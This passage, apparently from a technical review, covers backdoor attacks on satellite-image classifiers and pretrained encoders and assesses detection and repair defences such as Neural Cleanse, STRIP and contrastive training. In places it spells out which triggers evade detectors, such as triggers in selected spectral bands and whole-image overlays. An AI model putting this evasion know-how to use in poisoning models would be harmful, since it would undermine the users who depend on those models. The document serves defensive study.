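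Jin and colleagues attribute much of this persistence to training the network on the real task and the backdoor at the same time. Among versions of the network saved at different stages, those better at the clean task tended to keep a stronger backdoor after fine-tuning (a correlation of 0.54). They interpret this to mean that the backdoor shares features with the clean task, so fine-tuning cannot easily erase one without damaging the other. DAR survives distillation for a similar reason, because the network already uses its features for clean images.

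The attack fails when the victim's images look too different from those the attacker prepared the network for. With a network prepared for photographs of house numbers, the strict ASR was 45% when the victim fine-tuned on house numbers and 0.04% when the victim fine-tuned on handwritten digits, although the ten classes were the same. The change from RESISC45 to UC Merced was milder, as both datasets contain RGB images taken from above. By one measure of feature distance, it was still about ten times as large as the difference between two halves of RESISC45.

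A victim can also erase the backdoor by accident. When the victim's training set contained clean, correctly labelled copies of three quarters of the images the attacker had poisoned, the ASR fell from almost 100% to 7%, and with copies of all of them it fell to zero. An attacker who prepares the network with a popular public benchmark therefore risks losing the backdoor whenever someone fine-tunes on that benchmark.

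### Detecting a backdoor in a pretrained encoder

Neural Cleanse works label by label, so it does not suit an encoder, which has no labels. DECREE instead searches for a small patch that makes the encoder give almost the same features to every image. Han, Sun and colleagues (2024) found in *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders* that DECREE's reconstructed patches were good enough to identify backdoored encoders but not to repair them.

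Neither method worked against Poison-then-Hide on RESISC45. DECREE flagged none of the ten backdoored networks (five as released and five after fine-tuning). Neural Cleanse flagged one, but "parking lot" was not among the five classes it ranked as most suspicious. Neither method flagged any of the ten clean networks. Both methods search for a compact trigger, but this trigger covers the whole image, and in the released networks the attacker had also suppressed its effect.

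Repairs often failed too. MARTINI, which reconstructs a trigger and retrains the network to resist it, reduced clean accuracy from 92% to 62% without lowering the attack success rate (ASR). Further fine-tuning on clean data restored the accuracy, but the ASR was still 81.5%. Pruning neurons that were rarely active weakened the backdoor but did not remove it.

MIMIC, the method that Han and colleagues propose, did better. When MIMIC repaired the released network before the victim fine-tuned it, the ASR reached 20%, compared with 87% without the repair. Applied after fine-tuning, MIMIC cut the ASR from 87% to 0.3%, though further fine-tuning brought it back to about 7%. Jin and colleagues modified the method, using a clean reference encoder as the teacher and the suspect encoder as the student. Han and colleagues instead distil the suspect encoder into a new network with random weights, using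 less than 5% of the clean data. Starting from the suspect weights might explain why the backdoor returned. A team that already has a clean encoder of the same design could use that encoder instead of repairing the suspect one.

CLIP-Inspector was the clear success. It flagged all five backdoored CLIP networks and reduced the ASR to 2.15%, with clean accuracy at 95%. That ASR is close to the share of parking lots in a balanced set with 45 classes, about 2.2%, so the backdoor had essentially gone. Jin and colleagues had to adapt the method to their setting, and it works only on CLIP. They list no results for clean CLIP networks, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

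A team can also leave the network as it is and screen each image. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers an image piece by piece and tracks how its features change. A clean image's features change gradually, while a triggered image's features barely change while the trigger dominates them, then jump once enough of it is covered. Across four attacks on encoders, one of them tried on two network designs, BackdoorIDS caught 83% to 97% of the triggered images but also flagged 17% to 28% of the clean ones. DeDe, which flags images that a decoder cannot reconstruct well from their features, caught 7% to 89% of the triggered images in the same tests, with similar false-alarm rates.

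Those false alarms would be a serious problem in mapping. If ten tiles in a set of 10,000 carried a trigger, BackdoorIDS would find eight or nine of them but also flag at least 1,700 clean tiles. The BackdoorIDS tests used house numbers, traffic signs and everyday photographs. Overhead images could be harder, because a clean tile with one small ship on open water might also change abruptly when the ship is covered. DeDe did poorly in a test on overhead images. Against Poison-then-Hide on RESISC45, it rejected 79% of clean tiles for ResNet-50 and 89% for CLIP.

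### Geospatial foundation models

A geospatial foundation model is a network pretrained on large amounts of Earth-observation data so that others can adapt it to many tasks, such as flood mapping, crop mapping and forest monitoring. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (Corley, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026) audited 152 papers from 2019 to 2025 on these models and their predecessors. About 61% of the papers released model weights, so users can choose from more than 90 sets.

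Young, Gabtraupov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 models and surveyed eleven researchers at a conservation monitoring centre for *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* Four researchers said they could use a pretrained model for a new task, but only one said they could train or build one from scratch. Most potential users would therefore depend on someone else's weights. Nearly a third of the models came with no support beyond their source code, and almost none had a permanent archive. Without a permanent copy, a user may have nothing to compare a download with, though a match would not rule out a backdoor planted by the original publisher.

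No one appears to have published a backdoor test on a geospatial foundation model. Jin and colleagues come closest, but they started from networks pretrained on general images and used three colour bands. The risk to geospatial models is therefore inferred from other networks. An attacker would also have to publish the model or be able to replace the published file. *DSBA* (2026) presents another attack on image encoders and acknowledges that it applies only when users take an encoder from an untrusted source.

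Ordinary benchmark scores would probably not reveal a backdoor. Corley and colleagues found 252 cases in which at least two papers reported a score for the same model on the same benchmark, using the same general method of evaluation. In 47 of these cases the scores differed by five percentage points or more, so a model that had lost two or three points of clean accuracy to a backdoor would not stand out.

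### What satellite data might do to an inherited backdoor

No experiment has measured how extra bands or a replaced input layer affect an inherited backdoor, so what follows is inferred from how the networks work.

If the network was pretrained on ordinary photographs, the change of domain should help the victim, because a trigger tuned to photographs has to survive both the different appearance of satellite tiles and the fine-tuning needed to adapt to them. The failure on handwritten digits shows that a change of appearance can completely break the link between a trigger and its target. A parking-lot backdoor prepared on sharp aerial images might fail in the same way on Sentinel-2 images, where a car is smaller than a pixel. A backdoor that aims only to cause mistakes, like the one in the traffic-sign test, depends less on the victim's classes and might carry over more easily if the team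 freezes the layers.

The effect of extra bands depends on what the team does with the first layer. Suppose it keeps the filters for red, green and blue and adds new weights for Sentinel-2's other ten bands. An overlay $\delta$ in the three colour bands then changes a filter's total response by

$$\Delta r = \sum_{b\,\in\,\{R,G,B\}} w_b * \delta_b$$

where $w_b$ holds the filter's weights for band $b$ and $*$ means sliding the filter across the overlay. The other ten bands do not appear in the expression. The overlay therefore changes the filter's response exactly as it did in the original network, until training changes the colour weights. The later layers receive that change on top of unfamiliar data, which may or may not disrupt the backdoor.

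A team might instead copy the average of the colour weights to all 13 bands and multiply them by 3/13, to keep the total response about the same. An overlay in only the colour bands would then have about 23% of its original effect. The same overlay in all 13 bands would have roughly its full effect, so a team that tested only with colour triggers could miss the backdoor. A new first layer with random weights seems most likely to break an inherited backdoor, because the deeper layers would no longer receive the patterns they had learned to recognise.

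A geospatial foundation model removes most of these obstacles. If it already accepts all 13 bands, the team has no reason to replace the first layer. Its pretraining images also resemble the victim's, and its publisher could have hidden the trigger in bands that people rarely look at. Users often freeze such a model and train only a small classifier on its features, which Corley and colleagues treat as a standard evaluation method in their audit. With frozen layers, the attacker would not need a method as elaborate as Poison-then-Hide, and a 2019-style latent backdoor might be enough.

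## General-purpose defences tested on satellite images

Most defences that worked on digits, traffic signs and faces have done badly on satellite images. The exception is STRIP, which screens incoming images and did better than its testers' conclusions suggest. It is hard to tell whether satellite data caused the failures, because Islam and colleagues, who ran most of the tests, did not run the same defences on ordinary images.

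Eight defences were tested on the small four-layer network backdoored on EuroSAT. Activation Clustering examines the training data. Neural Cleanse, TABOR, DeepInspect, GangSweep and Pixel Backdoor search the finished model for a trigger, and STRIP checks each new image. Fine-Pruning tries to repair the model without first checking whether it has a backdoor. The trigger was a white square, and the table shows how many sizes of square each defence worked against, depending on which bands contained it.

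| Defence | All 13 bands | Seven less important bands | Six important bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Clustering | 1 of 9 | not reported | not reported |
| Neural Cleanse | 1 of 8 | not reported | not reported |
| TABOR | 2 of 9 | not reported | not reported |
| DeepInspect | 2 of 9 | not reported | not reported |
| Pixel Backdoor | 1 of 9 | not reported | not reported |
| GangSweep | 2 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
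| STRIP | 6 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Fine-Pruning | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

### Sorting the training data

A real river and a stamped forest may both carry the label "River", but the network arrives at that label in different ways. Activation Clustering, the method that Chen, Carvalho and colleagues proposed in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, looks for this difference. The defender runs every tile labelled "River" through the trained network, records the activations of a late layer and compresses them to a few numbers per tile. A standard algorithm called k-means then splits the tiles into two groups, and the defender checks how cleanly the groups separate. For a single tile, the usual measure is the silhouette score:

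$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

Here $a$ is the tile's average distance to the rest of its own group and $b$ is its average distance to the other group. If $a = 2$ and $b = 8$, the score is 0.75. If $a = 5$ and $b = 6$, the score is 0.17, and the split probably means little. A high average score across the class suggests that the class contains two different kinds of tile, one of which may be poison.

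On EuroSAT, Activation Clustering detected the backdoor only when the attacker used the largest square, 10 × 10 pixels. Detection should have been easy, because the poisoned share was so large. Each class has 2,000 to 3,000 tiles, and the attacker relabelled up to 2,700 stamped tiles as "River", so about half of the tiles with that label carried the square.

The choice of layer might explain this. Islam and colleagues describe clustering the activations of the last layer. If they meant the ten output neurons, a stamped forest and a real river would look almost identical there, because the network classifies both as rivers with high confidence. An earlier layer would preserve more of the difference. Clean classes can also split into two clusters, for instance rivers that run through forest and rivers that run through farmland. The scores of clean classes would show how much separation is normal,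 but the paper does not report them.

Activation Clustering also needs the poisoned training data. Islam and colleagues assume an attacker who trains the model for a client and has no reason to hand over the stamped tiles. The method makes more sense for a team that downloads a labelled dataset and trains its own network.

### Searching the model for a trigger

Neural Cleanse, which looks for an unusually small trigger, needs only the finished model and some clean images. Turning every kind of tile into a river normally takes large changes to the image, but in a backdoored network a small square is enough. For each class $t$, the search uses clean images $x$ from the other classes to find

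$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \sum_x \mathcal{L}\big(F_\Theta(x'),\,t\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

The stamped image $x'$ comes from the formula given earlier, with mask $m$ and pattern $\Delta$. The first term falls as more images receive the label $t$. The second penalises the mask's size $|m|$, the sum of its values, which is 25 for a solid 5 × 5 square. Wang and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ during the search so that more than 99% of the stamped images still receive the label $t$.

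The search produces one mask per class, and an outlier test then looks for a mask that is suspiciously small. Suppose a classifier has ten classes, and the mask sizes are 40, 42, 44, 45, 46, 48, 50, 51, 53 and, for "River", 12. The median is 45.5. The distances from the median, in order, are 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5, 5.5, 5.5, 7.5 and 33.5, and their own median, the median absolute deviation (MAD), is 4. The anomaly index for "River" is

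$$\frac{|12-45.5|}{1.4826\times 4} = \frac{33.5}{5.93} \approx 5.6$$

The constant 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. Wang and colleagues flag a class if its mask is small and its index is above 2, so "River" is clearly suspicious. If its mask size had been 38, the index would have been 7.5 / 5.93, or about 1.3, and the model would have passed. Given the other nine masks, the cut-off is a mask size just under 34.

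An index above 2 is weaker evidence of a backdoor than *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) suggests. The paper takes it to mean that the model is more than 95% likely to have a backdoor, but the 95% figure is about whether a single mask is an outlier, and the defender tests one mask for every class. If clean masks follow a normal distribution, each has about a 2.3% chance of falling that far below the median, so with ten classes, roughly one clean model in five would have at least one flagged class. The same calculation predicts about 29 false flags for a face-recognition network with 1,283 people, and Wang and colleagues found 23.

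The test also works poorly with very few classes. Brewer's road data has three, and with three masks the smallest is flagged only if it is at least about three times as far from the middle one as the largest is. Masks of 100, 400 and 600 would give an index of 1.0, so the smallest would not be flagged even though it is a quarter of the size of the next smallest.

The other four methods change how the search works:

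- TABOR adds penalties for reconstructed triggers that are large, scattered or cover the main object, in order to reduce false alarms.
- DeepInspect trains a generator, a network that turns random noise into candidate triggers for each class, and does not need the original data.
- GangSweep also trains a generator, but this one produces a separate change for each image. In a backdoored model, the changes that lead to the target class look much the same on every image.
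- Pixel Backdoor drops the mask and searches directly for the pixel changes, which tends to give smaller triggers.

### How the searches did on overhead images

In the first tests, Brewer and colleagues applied Activation Clustering and Neural Cleanse to their backdoored networks and judged existing defences "generally ineffective" against this style of attack on satellite data. Their abstract gives no detection rates. Islam and colleagues describe the result more mildly, saying the two defences were not always effective. Brewer's team then developed a version of Activation Clustering that accounts for class similarity.

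Some of these failures may have come from the attack, whose success rate fell to zero for some combinations of classes. A defence cannot find a backdoor that the network never learned. The attack also seems to have made the network classify tiles from one chosen class as another, whereas the standard Neural Cleanse search looks for a pattern that works on images from every class. Wang and colleagues recommend searching each pair of source and target classes separately in such cases, and they found a single-pair backdoor in a digit classifier this way. On UC Merced, this method would require 420 searches instead of 21.

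Neural Cleanse is much better suited to Islam and colleagues' attack, because the square should turn any tile into the target class. They ran the method on four datasets and counted it as successful when it identified the correct target. The table covers squares in every band, and a few of their results are missing.

| Dataset | Bands | Small network | ResNet-20 | ResNet-56 | EfficientNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
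| EuroSAT | 13 | 1 of 8 | 2 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| So2Sat | 10 | 1 of 9 | not tested | 1 of 6 | not tested |
| Sat-4 | 4 | 2 of 9 | 6 of 9 | not tested | not tested |
| Sat-6 | 4 | 0 of 9 | 2 of 9 | not tested | not tested |

That makes 20 successes in 86 attempts. In their discussion, Islam and colleagues cite only the best EuroSAT result, five out of nine.

Wang and colleagues found squares of up to 14 × 14 pixels in traffic-sign images, or 19% of the image, so the squares on EuroSAT, which cover at most 2.4% of the tile, were not too big to detect. Using one mask for all bands cannot explain these failures either, because it causes trouble when the trigger occupies only some bands, and here the square was in every band.

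The smallest trigger, a white square of 2 × 2 pixels, made the networks classify every EuroSAT tile as a river, so a mask of size 4 would have been enough. Among the nine other masks in the worked example, a mask of that size would have an index of 7. Yet Neural Cleanse missed this backdoor on all four networks. Unless the masks for the clean classes were also tiny, or varied enormously in size, the search must have settled on a mask much larger than the real trigger. The reconstructed triggers support this, since Islam and colleagues report that neither Neural Cleanse nor TABOR could recreate the planted squares accurately.

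The same thing happens on ordinary images. *Pick your Poison* (2023) notes that Neural Cleanse can get stuck on a poor solution and miss the patch attacks it was designed to catch. It can also find a powerful trigger for an unpoisoned class. On CIFAR-10, one reconstructed trigger looked like an airplane, so the network classified it as one. A few bright pixels in a line might similarly make a network classify a EuroSAT tile as "highway". The masks of clean classes would then be smaller, making the real trigger harder to spot.

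The other searches succeeded in only a few cases. DeepInspect detected the 2 × 2 and 5 × 5 squares, and Pixel Backdoor detected only the 2 × 2. TABOR succeeded twice but flagged several classes both times, so a defender would not have known which one the attacker had chosen. Together with Activation Clustering, these three methods succeeded in 6 of 36 cases. GangSweep reconstructed the 4 × 4 and 7 × 7 squares.

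Islam and colleagues give Neural Cleanse's detection results for only one trigger limited to some bands, a 9 × 9 square in the six important bands. The reconstructed trigger was much larger than in the all-band attack and resembled the one from a clean network, and its index stayed below 2. Neural Cleanse's use of one mask for all bands could explain this, but GangSweep, which can change each band separately, also failed on all nine squares in the important bands.

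### Screening incoming tiles

A team can check incoming images for triggers even if it cannot tell whether its model has a backdoor. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) relies on the fact that a good trigger works whatever else is in the image. The defender blends the incoming tile with many clean tiles, one at a time, and runs each blend through the network. Blending a clean highway tile with a forest tile lowers the network's confidence. If the highway tile has a trigger that survives the blending, the network still predicts the attacker's target class, such as river, with high confidence.

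The measure of uncertainty is entropy, averaged over the $N$ blends:

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_i y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}$$

where $y_{n,i}$ is the probability of class $i$ for blend $n$. A blend with probabilities of 0.5 for river, 0.3 for highway and 0.2 for forest has an entropy of 1.49. With 0.99 for river and 0.01 for highway, it is 0.08. The formula measures how unsure the network is about each blend, and ignores whether different blends get different labels. An overconfident network could therefore give a clean tile a low entropy too.

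The defender sets the threshold using clean images alone. On CIFAR-10, clean photographs had an average entropy of 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.30, so a threshold of 0.28 rejects about 1% of them. All 2,000 triggered photographs had entropy below that threshold. In the same paper, ten blends were enough for a traffic-sign classifier and added about 6 milliseconds per image, a short delay for most mapping work.

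The original STRIP method does not need poisoned samples, although Islam and colleagues say that it does and that a victim usually has none. Gao and colleagues explicitly assume that the defender has no triggered images and only a small set of clean ones. The victim in Islam and colleagues' scenario has such a clean set for checking accuracy. Triggered images are needed only to measure how many of them STRIP misses.

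The definitions of STRIP's error rates also differ. Gao and colleagues use "false rejection rate" for the share of clean images that STRIP flags and "false acceptance rate" for the share of triggered images that it lets through. Islam and colleagues define both terms as the share of clean images that STRIP flags. They report a false acceptance rate for each square and count anything above 1% as a failure.

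Their figures are probably the share of triggered tiles that STRIP missed. They range from 0% to 100%, so they are unlikely to be false-alarm rates, which the defender normally fixes in advance. The entropy plots also support this reading. With a 2 × 2 square in the important bands, where the reported rate is 7.39%, Islam and colleagues say some poisoned tiles have higher entropy and are harder to detect.

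On this reading, many of the "failures" were nearly successes. STRIP failed on one of the squares in the important bands because it missed 1.3% of the tiles, which means it caught 98.7%. Gao and colleagues would have failed by the same rule in one of their own digit tests, where STRIP missed 1.85% of the triggered images at a false rejection rate of 1%. The ranking of the attacks also depends on the cut-off:

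| Largest share of triggered tiles missed | All 13 bands | Seven less important bands | Six important bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| 5% | 7 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| 10% | 8 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 8 of 9 |

Under the 1% rule, squares placed in the important bands seem the hardest to detect, but under the 5% rule they are no harder to detect than squares placed in every band. The abstract's statement that "no method was able to defend" against the sub-band attack is too strong even by the 1% rule, because STRIP succeeded against eight of the 18 squares placed in only some of the bands.

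STRIP failed badly in a few cases. It missed 44.7% of the tiles with a 9 × 9 square in every band, 32.4% of those with a 10 × 10 square in the less important bands, and every tile with a 3 × 3 square in the important bands. Islam and colleagues do not report how many clean tiles STRIP flagged, so we can't tell whether a low miss rate came from good detection or from a threshold that also flagged many clean tiles. If STRIP flagged 1% of clean tiles, a team processing 10,000 of them would have to check about 100 by hand.

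STRIP is also less suited to triggers whose effect depends on the source class. In an all-to-all attack, such as Dräger and colleagues' overlay, blending a triggered tile with other tiles should change the predicted class. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could evade STRIP with such triggers. When they planted a trigger that worked on only seven of CIFAR-10's ten classes, triggered and clean images still had different entropy distributions, but they concluded that a defender would need triggered samples to use the difference.

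### Repairing the model

Fine-Pruning assumes that the backdoor uses neurons that clean images rarely activate. The defender removes the neurons that contribute least on clean images, then fine-tunes the rest to recover any lost accuracy. Fine-Pruning failed for every square and every choice of bands on EuroSAT. Islam and colleagues do not say how many neurons they removed or how often the attack still succeeded, so it is unclear whether heavier pruning would have worked or ruined the classifier. Wang and colleagues found that Fine-Pruning quickly reduced accuracy on one of their traffic-sign networks.

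In unlearning, the defender takes the trigger reconstructed by a search, stamps it on clean images, keeps their correct labels and trains the network a little more, so that it learns to ignore the trigger. Wang and colleagues used a tenth of the training data for most of their networks, stamped a fifth of that sample and trained for one epoch. The attack success rate fell below 7% on all six networks. The four with BadNets backdoors needed the stamped images, because the same training on clean images alone left the attack success rate above 93%.

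On EuroSAT, Islam and colleagues trained for 50 epochs with triggers reconstructed by Neural Cleanse and TABOR. They assumed the defender already knew that "River" was the target. The table gives the median attack success rate across the nine squares after this training.

| Bands holding the square | After unlearning with Neural Cleanse's trigger | After unlearning with TABOR's trigger |
|---|---|---|
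| All 13 | 18% | 41% |
| Seven less important | 24% | 13% |
| Six important | 98% | 100% |

The repairs outside the important bands worked better than these figures suggest. For the three largest squares, both methods reduced the success rate to between 9% and 15%. Rivers make up about a tenth of EuroSAT, so if Islam and colleagues included river tiles among their stamped test tiles, a success rate of around 10% would mean that the backdoor no longer worked. The repeated values of 9% to 11% suggest that they did include river tiles.

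Unlearning can therefore work even when the reconstructed trigger is inaccurate, but it is not reliable. When the trigger was a 3 × 3 square in every band, the attack success rate stayed at 100% with both methods. The paper does not report clean accuracy after the repair, so some of the successful repairs may have damaged the classifier.

A defender who doesn't know the target class could still reconstruct a trigger for each of the ten classes and unlearn all of them. Wang and colleagues did this on a traffic-sign network with a separate backdoor for every class, and the average attack success rate fell to 2.83%. They also found that unlearning triggers for classes wrongly flagged as backdoored reduced accuracy by less than a percentage point. Islam and colleagues did not try this on EuroSAT.

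Knowing the target did not help when the square was in the important bands. With Neural Cleanse's trigger, the success rate fell to 14% for the 2 × 2 square but stayed at 72% or more for the other eight. This pattern is too consistent to be chance. The shared mask can't fully explain it, because the mask should cause the same trouble in the less important bands, where unlearning worked about as well as it did against the all-band attack. Perhaps the search found natural river-like patterns in the bands that the network uses to recognise rivers, and the network unlearned those instead of the square. One way to test this would be to reconstruct the trigger with a separate mask for each band.

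### Satellite data, small networks or poor settings

These defences can work on small networks and after transfer learning on a small dataset. Wang and colleagues detected a backdoor in a digit classifier with only two convolutional layers, and STRIP worked in Gao and colleagues' main tests, where no network had more than about 310,000 weights. Neural Cleanse also found the backdoor in a face-recognition network that started from a pretrained network and was trained on just 5,850 images, each 224 pixels wide.

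The choice of network seemed to affect the results on overhead images. Neural Cleanse did better on ResNet-20 than on the small network for all three datasets on which Islam and colleagues tried both. In total, it succeeded 10 times out of 27 on ResNet-20 and 3 times out of 26 on the small network. But greater depth did not always help, since ResNet-56 had no successes on EuroSAT. Islam and colleagues tried the other seven defences in the first table only on the small network, and some of them might have done better on another design.

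The number of bands does not explain the results well. On ResNet-20, Neural Cleanse succeeded for six squares on Sat-4 and two on Sat-6, although both datasets have four bands and come from the same aerial survey. It also succeeded for two on EuroSAT, which has 13 bands. The high score on Sat-4 may be partly luck, since the outlier test compares only four masks on that dataset.

Many of the failures in the all-band attack more likely came from unstable methods and unsuitable settings. With a square in every band, STRIP missed no tiles when the square was 7 × 7 or 10 × 10 but almost half when it was 9 × 9. The size of the square does not explain such a jump. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) reports similar instability on ordinary images, where Neural Cleanse gave wrong results for some trigger sizes, shapes and patterns. Islam and colleagues report only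 one result for each square and no search settings for Neural Cleanse, so readers cannot distinguish failures caused by chance from those caused by poor settings.

Newer work has not filled this gap. Neural Cleanse also did poorly in Jin and colleagues' 2026 tests, but they used a whole-image overlay, which is hard for the method to handle on any kind of image. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) reports improvements to several well-known detectors, but its tests used CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet and traffic signs.

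A convincing test would start by running each defence on CIFAR-10 to confirm that the code and settings reproduce its published results. Researchers could then apply the defence to the same network design trained on EuroSAT, first with the three colour bands and then with all 13. Several training runs for each combination of defence and image set would show how much the results vary by chance, and an equal number of clean networks would give the false-alarm rate. If a defence worked on CIFAR-10 and on EuroSAT's colour bands but failed once the other ten were added, the extra bands would be the likely cause. If it already failed on the colour bands, the cause could be the overhead scenes themselves or settings chosen for photographs.

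## Defences designed for Earth-observation data

Several teams have designed defences for satellite, aerial or radar images. The most detailed results come from a segmentation network for drone images, which kept the attack success rate (ASR) below 8%. No independent team appears to have repeated that test or checked any of the other defences. Most of the methods could just as easily protect networks trained on ordinary photographs, because they don't rely on extra spectral bands, repeated images of one place or known distances on the ground.

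### Allowing for similar classes

After testing existing defences, Brewer and colleagues proposed their own, Class Similarity-Enhanced Activation Clustering (CSAC). It extends Activation Clustering, which can wrongly flag a class as poisoned if it contains two kinds of genuine tile.

Chen and colleagues, who proposed the original method, describe a further check that helps to tell these cases apart. The defender removes one of the two groups from the training data, trains a new network on the rest and uses it to classify the removed tiles. The new network has never seen their labels, so if the tiles are poisoned it should recognise most of them as the source class. The check produces a ratio:

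$$\frac{l}{p}$$

Here $l$ is the number of removed tiles that the new network assigns to their existing label, and $p$ is the number it assigns to the most common other label. A ratio $l/p$ below a threshold, typically 1, suggests that the removed tiles are poisoned.

Suppose an attacker has relabelled ten forest tiles "runway". The new network classifies nine as forest and one as runway, so the ratio is 1/9, or 0.11, and the check correctly flags them. Now suppose the removed group consists of 40 correctly labelled tiles of dense housing, and the new network classifies 15 as dense housing, 22 as medium-density housing and three as something else. The ratio is 15/22, or 0.68, and the check wrongly flags these too.

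Knowing how similar the classes are could prevent this kind of false alarm. A ratio of 0.68 is weak evidence of an attack between two housing classes but would be unusual between forest and runway, so a defender could require a lower ratio before flagging similar classes. Brewer's dissertation includes class similarity matrices and analyses similarity to the trigger. Such a correction would also matter for the road images, since the classifier put about a fifth of them in a neighbouring class even without an attack.

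Brewer and colleagues call their method "a diagnostic approach for the detection of poisoning vulnerability". It does not change the network, so to remove a backdoor the team would still have to delete or relabel the poisoned tiles and train again. The cautious wording fits the team's poor results with existing defences. The summary of Brewer's dissertation makes a stronger claim, presenting the technique as a way to "mitigate these vulnerabilities", which a diagnosis can do only indirectly.

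The word "vulnerability" could mean that a network already has a backdoor or that a clean network would be easy to poison. Diagnosing either would be useful. The attack's success depended on the classes, so a team that knew the weak class combinations before training could check those labels most carefully.

Like Activation Clustering, which it extends, CSAC presumably needs the training tiles as well as the network, so it suits a team training on someone else's dataset but not one that has downloaded a finished model. The abstract gives no detection rates for CSAC, and the later tests on EuroSAT included plain Activation Clustering but not CSAC.

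### Detecting backdoored models with a generative network

*Detecting trojans in satellite imagery AI applications* (Vaidyanathan and Danet, 2022) describes a way to check a finished model for Trojans, another name for backdoors. The method uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two networks are trained against each other, one to generate artificial examples and the other to tell them from real ones.

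In a test on a land-use classifier for satellite images, the method had a reported detection accuracy of 89%. It does not depend on the classifier's internal design and makes no firm assumptions about the trigger's size or pattern, the target classes or how the attacker inserted the backdoor. It would therefore suit a team that has downloaded a model and knows nothing about its training.

The usefulness of 89% accuracy depends on how common backdoors are. If the method is equally accurate on clean and backdoored models, and ten of 1,000 downloaded models have a backdoor, it would catch about nine of the ten but also flag about 109 clean models. Only about one in 13 flagged models would be backdoored. The abstract does not give separate error rates for clean and backdoored models or say how many of each were in the test. If 89% of the test models were clean, a program that labelled every model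 clean would also have scored 89%.

The result also contrasts with the EuroSAT tests, in which DeepInspect and GangSweep, two other generator-based detectors, did poorly. Nobody has run all three on the same models, so the difference could come from the method, the attacks or the data. Vaidyanathan and Danet say their approach extends easily to object detection, but they demonstrate it only on classification.

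### Segmentation networks that resist triggers

Two papers from 2023 build the defence into a segmentation network. *Robust Feature-Guided Generative Adversarial Network for Aerial Image Semantic Segmentation* is specifically about backdoors. Its network, RFGAN, has one component that extracts features of the whole image and another that extracts edges. These features are meant to filter out the trigger. A generator uses them to produce both the segmentation and a clean version of the image, and a second network evaluates its output, as in any GAN.

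The experiments used two sets of drone images, UAVid and Semantic Drone. The table shows the all-to-one results for RFGAN and five ordinary segmentation networks on each dataset. HBA is a hidden backdoor attack designed for segmentation. The loss of clean accuracy is the percentage-point drop in the share of pixels that the network labels correctly on images without the trigger.

| Attack and dataset | ASR, ordinary networks | ASR, RFGAN | Loss of clean accuracy, ordinary networks | Loss of clean accuracy, RFGAN |
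|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, UAVid | 53–82% | 5.9% | 17–25 | 1.1 |
| HBA, UAVid | 49–88% | 4.5% | 23–59 | 3.3 |
| WaNet, Semantic Drone | 60–80% | 3.3% | 18–28 | 4.3 |
| WABA, Semantic Drone | 63–75% | 2.9% | 48–58 | 5.4 |

When the attacker changed only one class into another, the attack success rate against RFGAN was between 2.9% and 7.8%. Without any attack, RFGAN was more accurate than any of the ordinary networks, labelling 95.8% of pixels correctly on UAVid and 92.9% on Semantic Drone.

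The attacks on the ordinary networks look strange, however, because they lowered clean accuracy by 17 to 59 points, which any victim would notice. WABA did far less damage in Dräger and colleagues' own segmentation tests. RFGAN clearly worked against heavily damaging poison, but an attack that preserves clean accuracy might be harder to filter out.

The comparison also includes no other defence. The ordinary networks were designed for accurate segmentation, so the results can't show whether RFGAN does better than a defence such as Fine-Pruning applied to one of them.

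The edge component seems to contribute more than the whole-image component. On UAVid, the network's segmentation score in the all-to-one test was 34 out of 100 with neither component, 63 with only the whole-image component, 75 with only the edge component and 89 with both. Relying on edges makes sense against WABA, which doesn't alter an image's fine details. The white square used in BadNets has sharp edges, so an edge extractor would pick it up. RFGAN's ASR was indeed higher for BadNets than for WABA, but the two attacks were tested on different datasets.

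RFGAN replaces the whole segmentation network, so the defender has to train the model. It offers no way to check or repair a model that somebody else has trained.

The other network, RIFENet, has a broader aim. *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Aerial Image Semantic Segmentation* (2023) covers data poisoning in general, including attacks that simply make a network inaccurate, and treats backdoors as one kind. In its opening example, an existing segmentation network labels 92.9% of pixels correctly after training on clean images but only 12.6% on poisoned samples. Any accuracy test would reveal such an attack, and a defence against it may not stop a backdoor.

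RIFENet separately strengthens textures, object structure and relationships across the whole image, which its paper describes as hard to poison. Another module combines these features at several scales. The argument for textures is somewhat relevant to overhead images, because the texture of a ploughed field or forest canopy stays recognisable when the image rotates. But a repeated trigger can also act as a texture, so strengthening textures may not always help the defender.

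### Contrastive training

*Backdoor Defense for Remote Sensing Scene Classification Model Via Distributed Contrastive Learning* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) applies contrastive learning to satellite scene classifiers. Contrastive learning trains a network to produce similar features for altered copies of the same image, such as two random crops with slightly different colours, and different features for copies of different images.

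The reason it might help is visible in the usual training penalty for one copy:

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(h_i, h_i^{+})/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j\neq i} \exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(h_i, h_j)/\tau\big)}$$

Here $h_i$ is the features of that copy, $h_i^{+}$ is the features of the other copy of the same image, and the sum runs over all the other copies in the batch. The function sim measures how similar two sets of features are, and $\tau$ controls how strongly differences affect the penalty. The formula doesn't use labels, so labelling a stamped forest image "river" has no effect at this stage.

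The trigger can still affect the features. If it is a small square in the corner, random crops will often leave it in one copy of the tile and cut it out of the other. Training then pushes the network to give both copies the same features, which teaches the network to ignore the square. An overlay such as WABA covers the whole tile and survives every crop, so the network can use it to match the two copies. Contrastive training without labels should therefore protect better against patches than against overlays.

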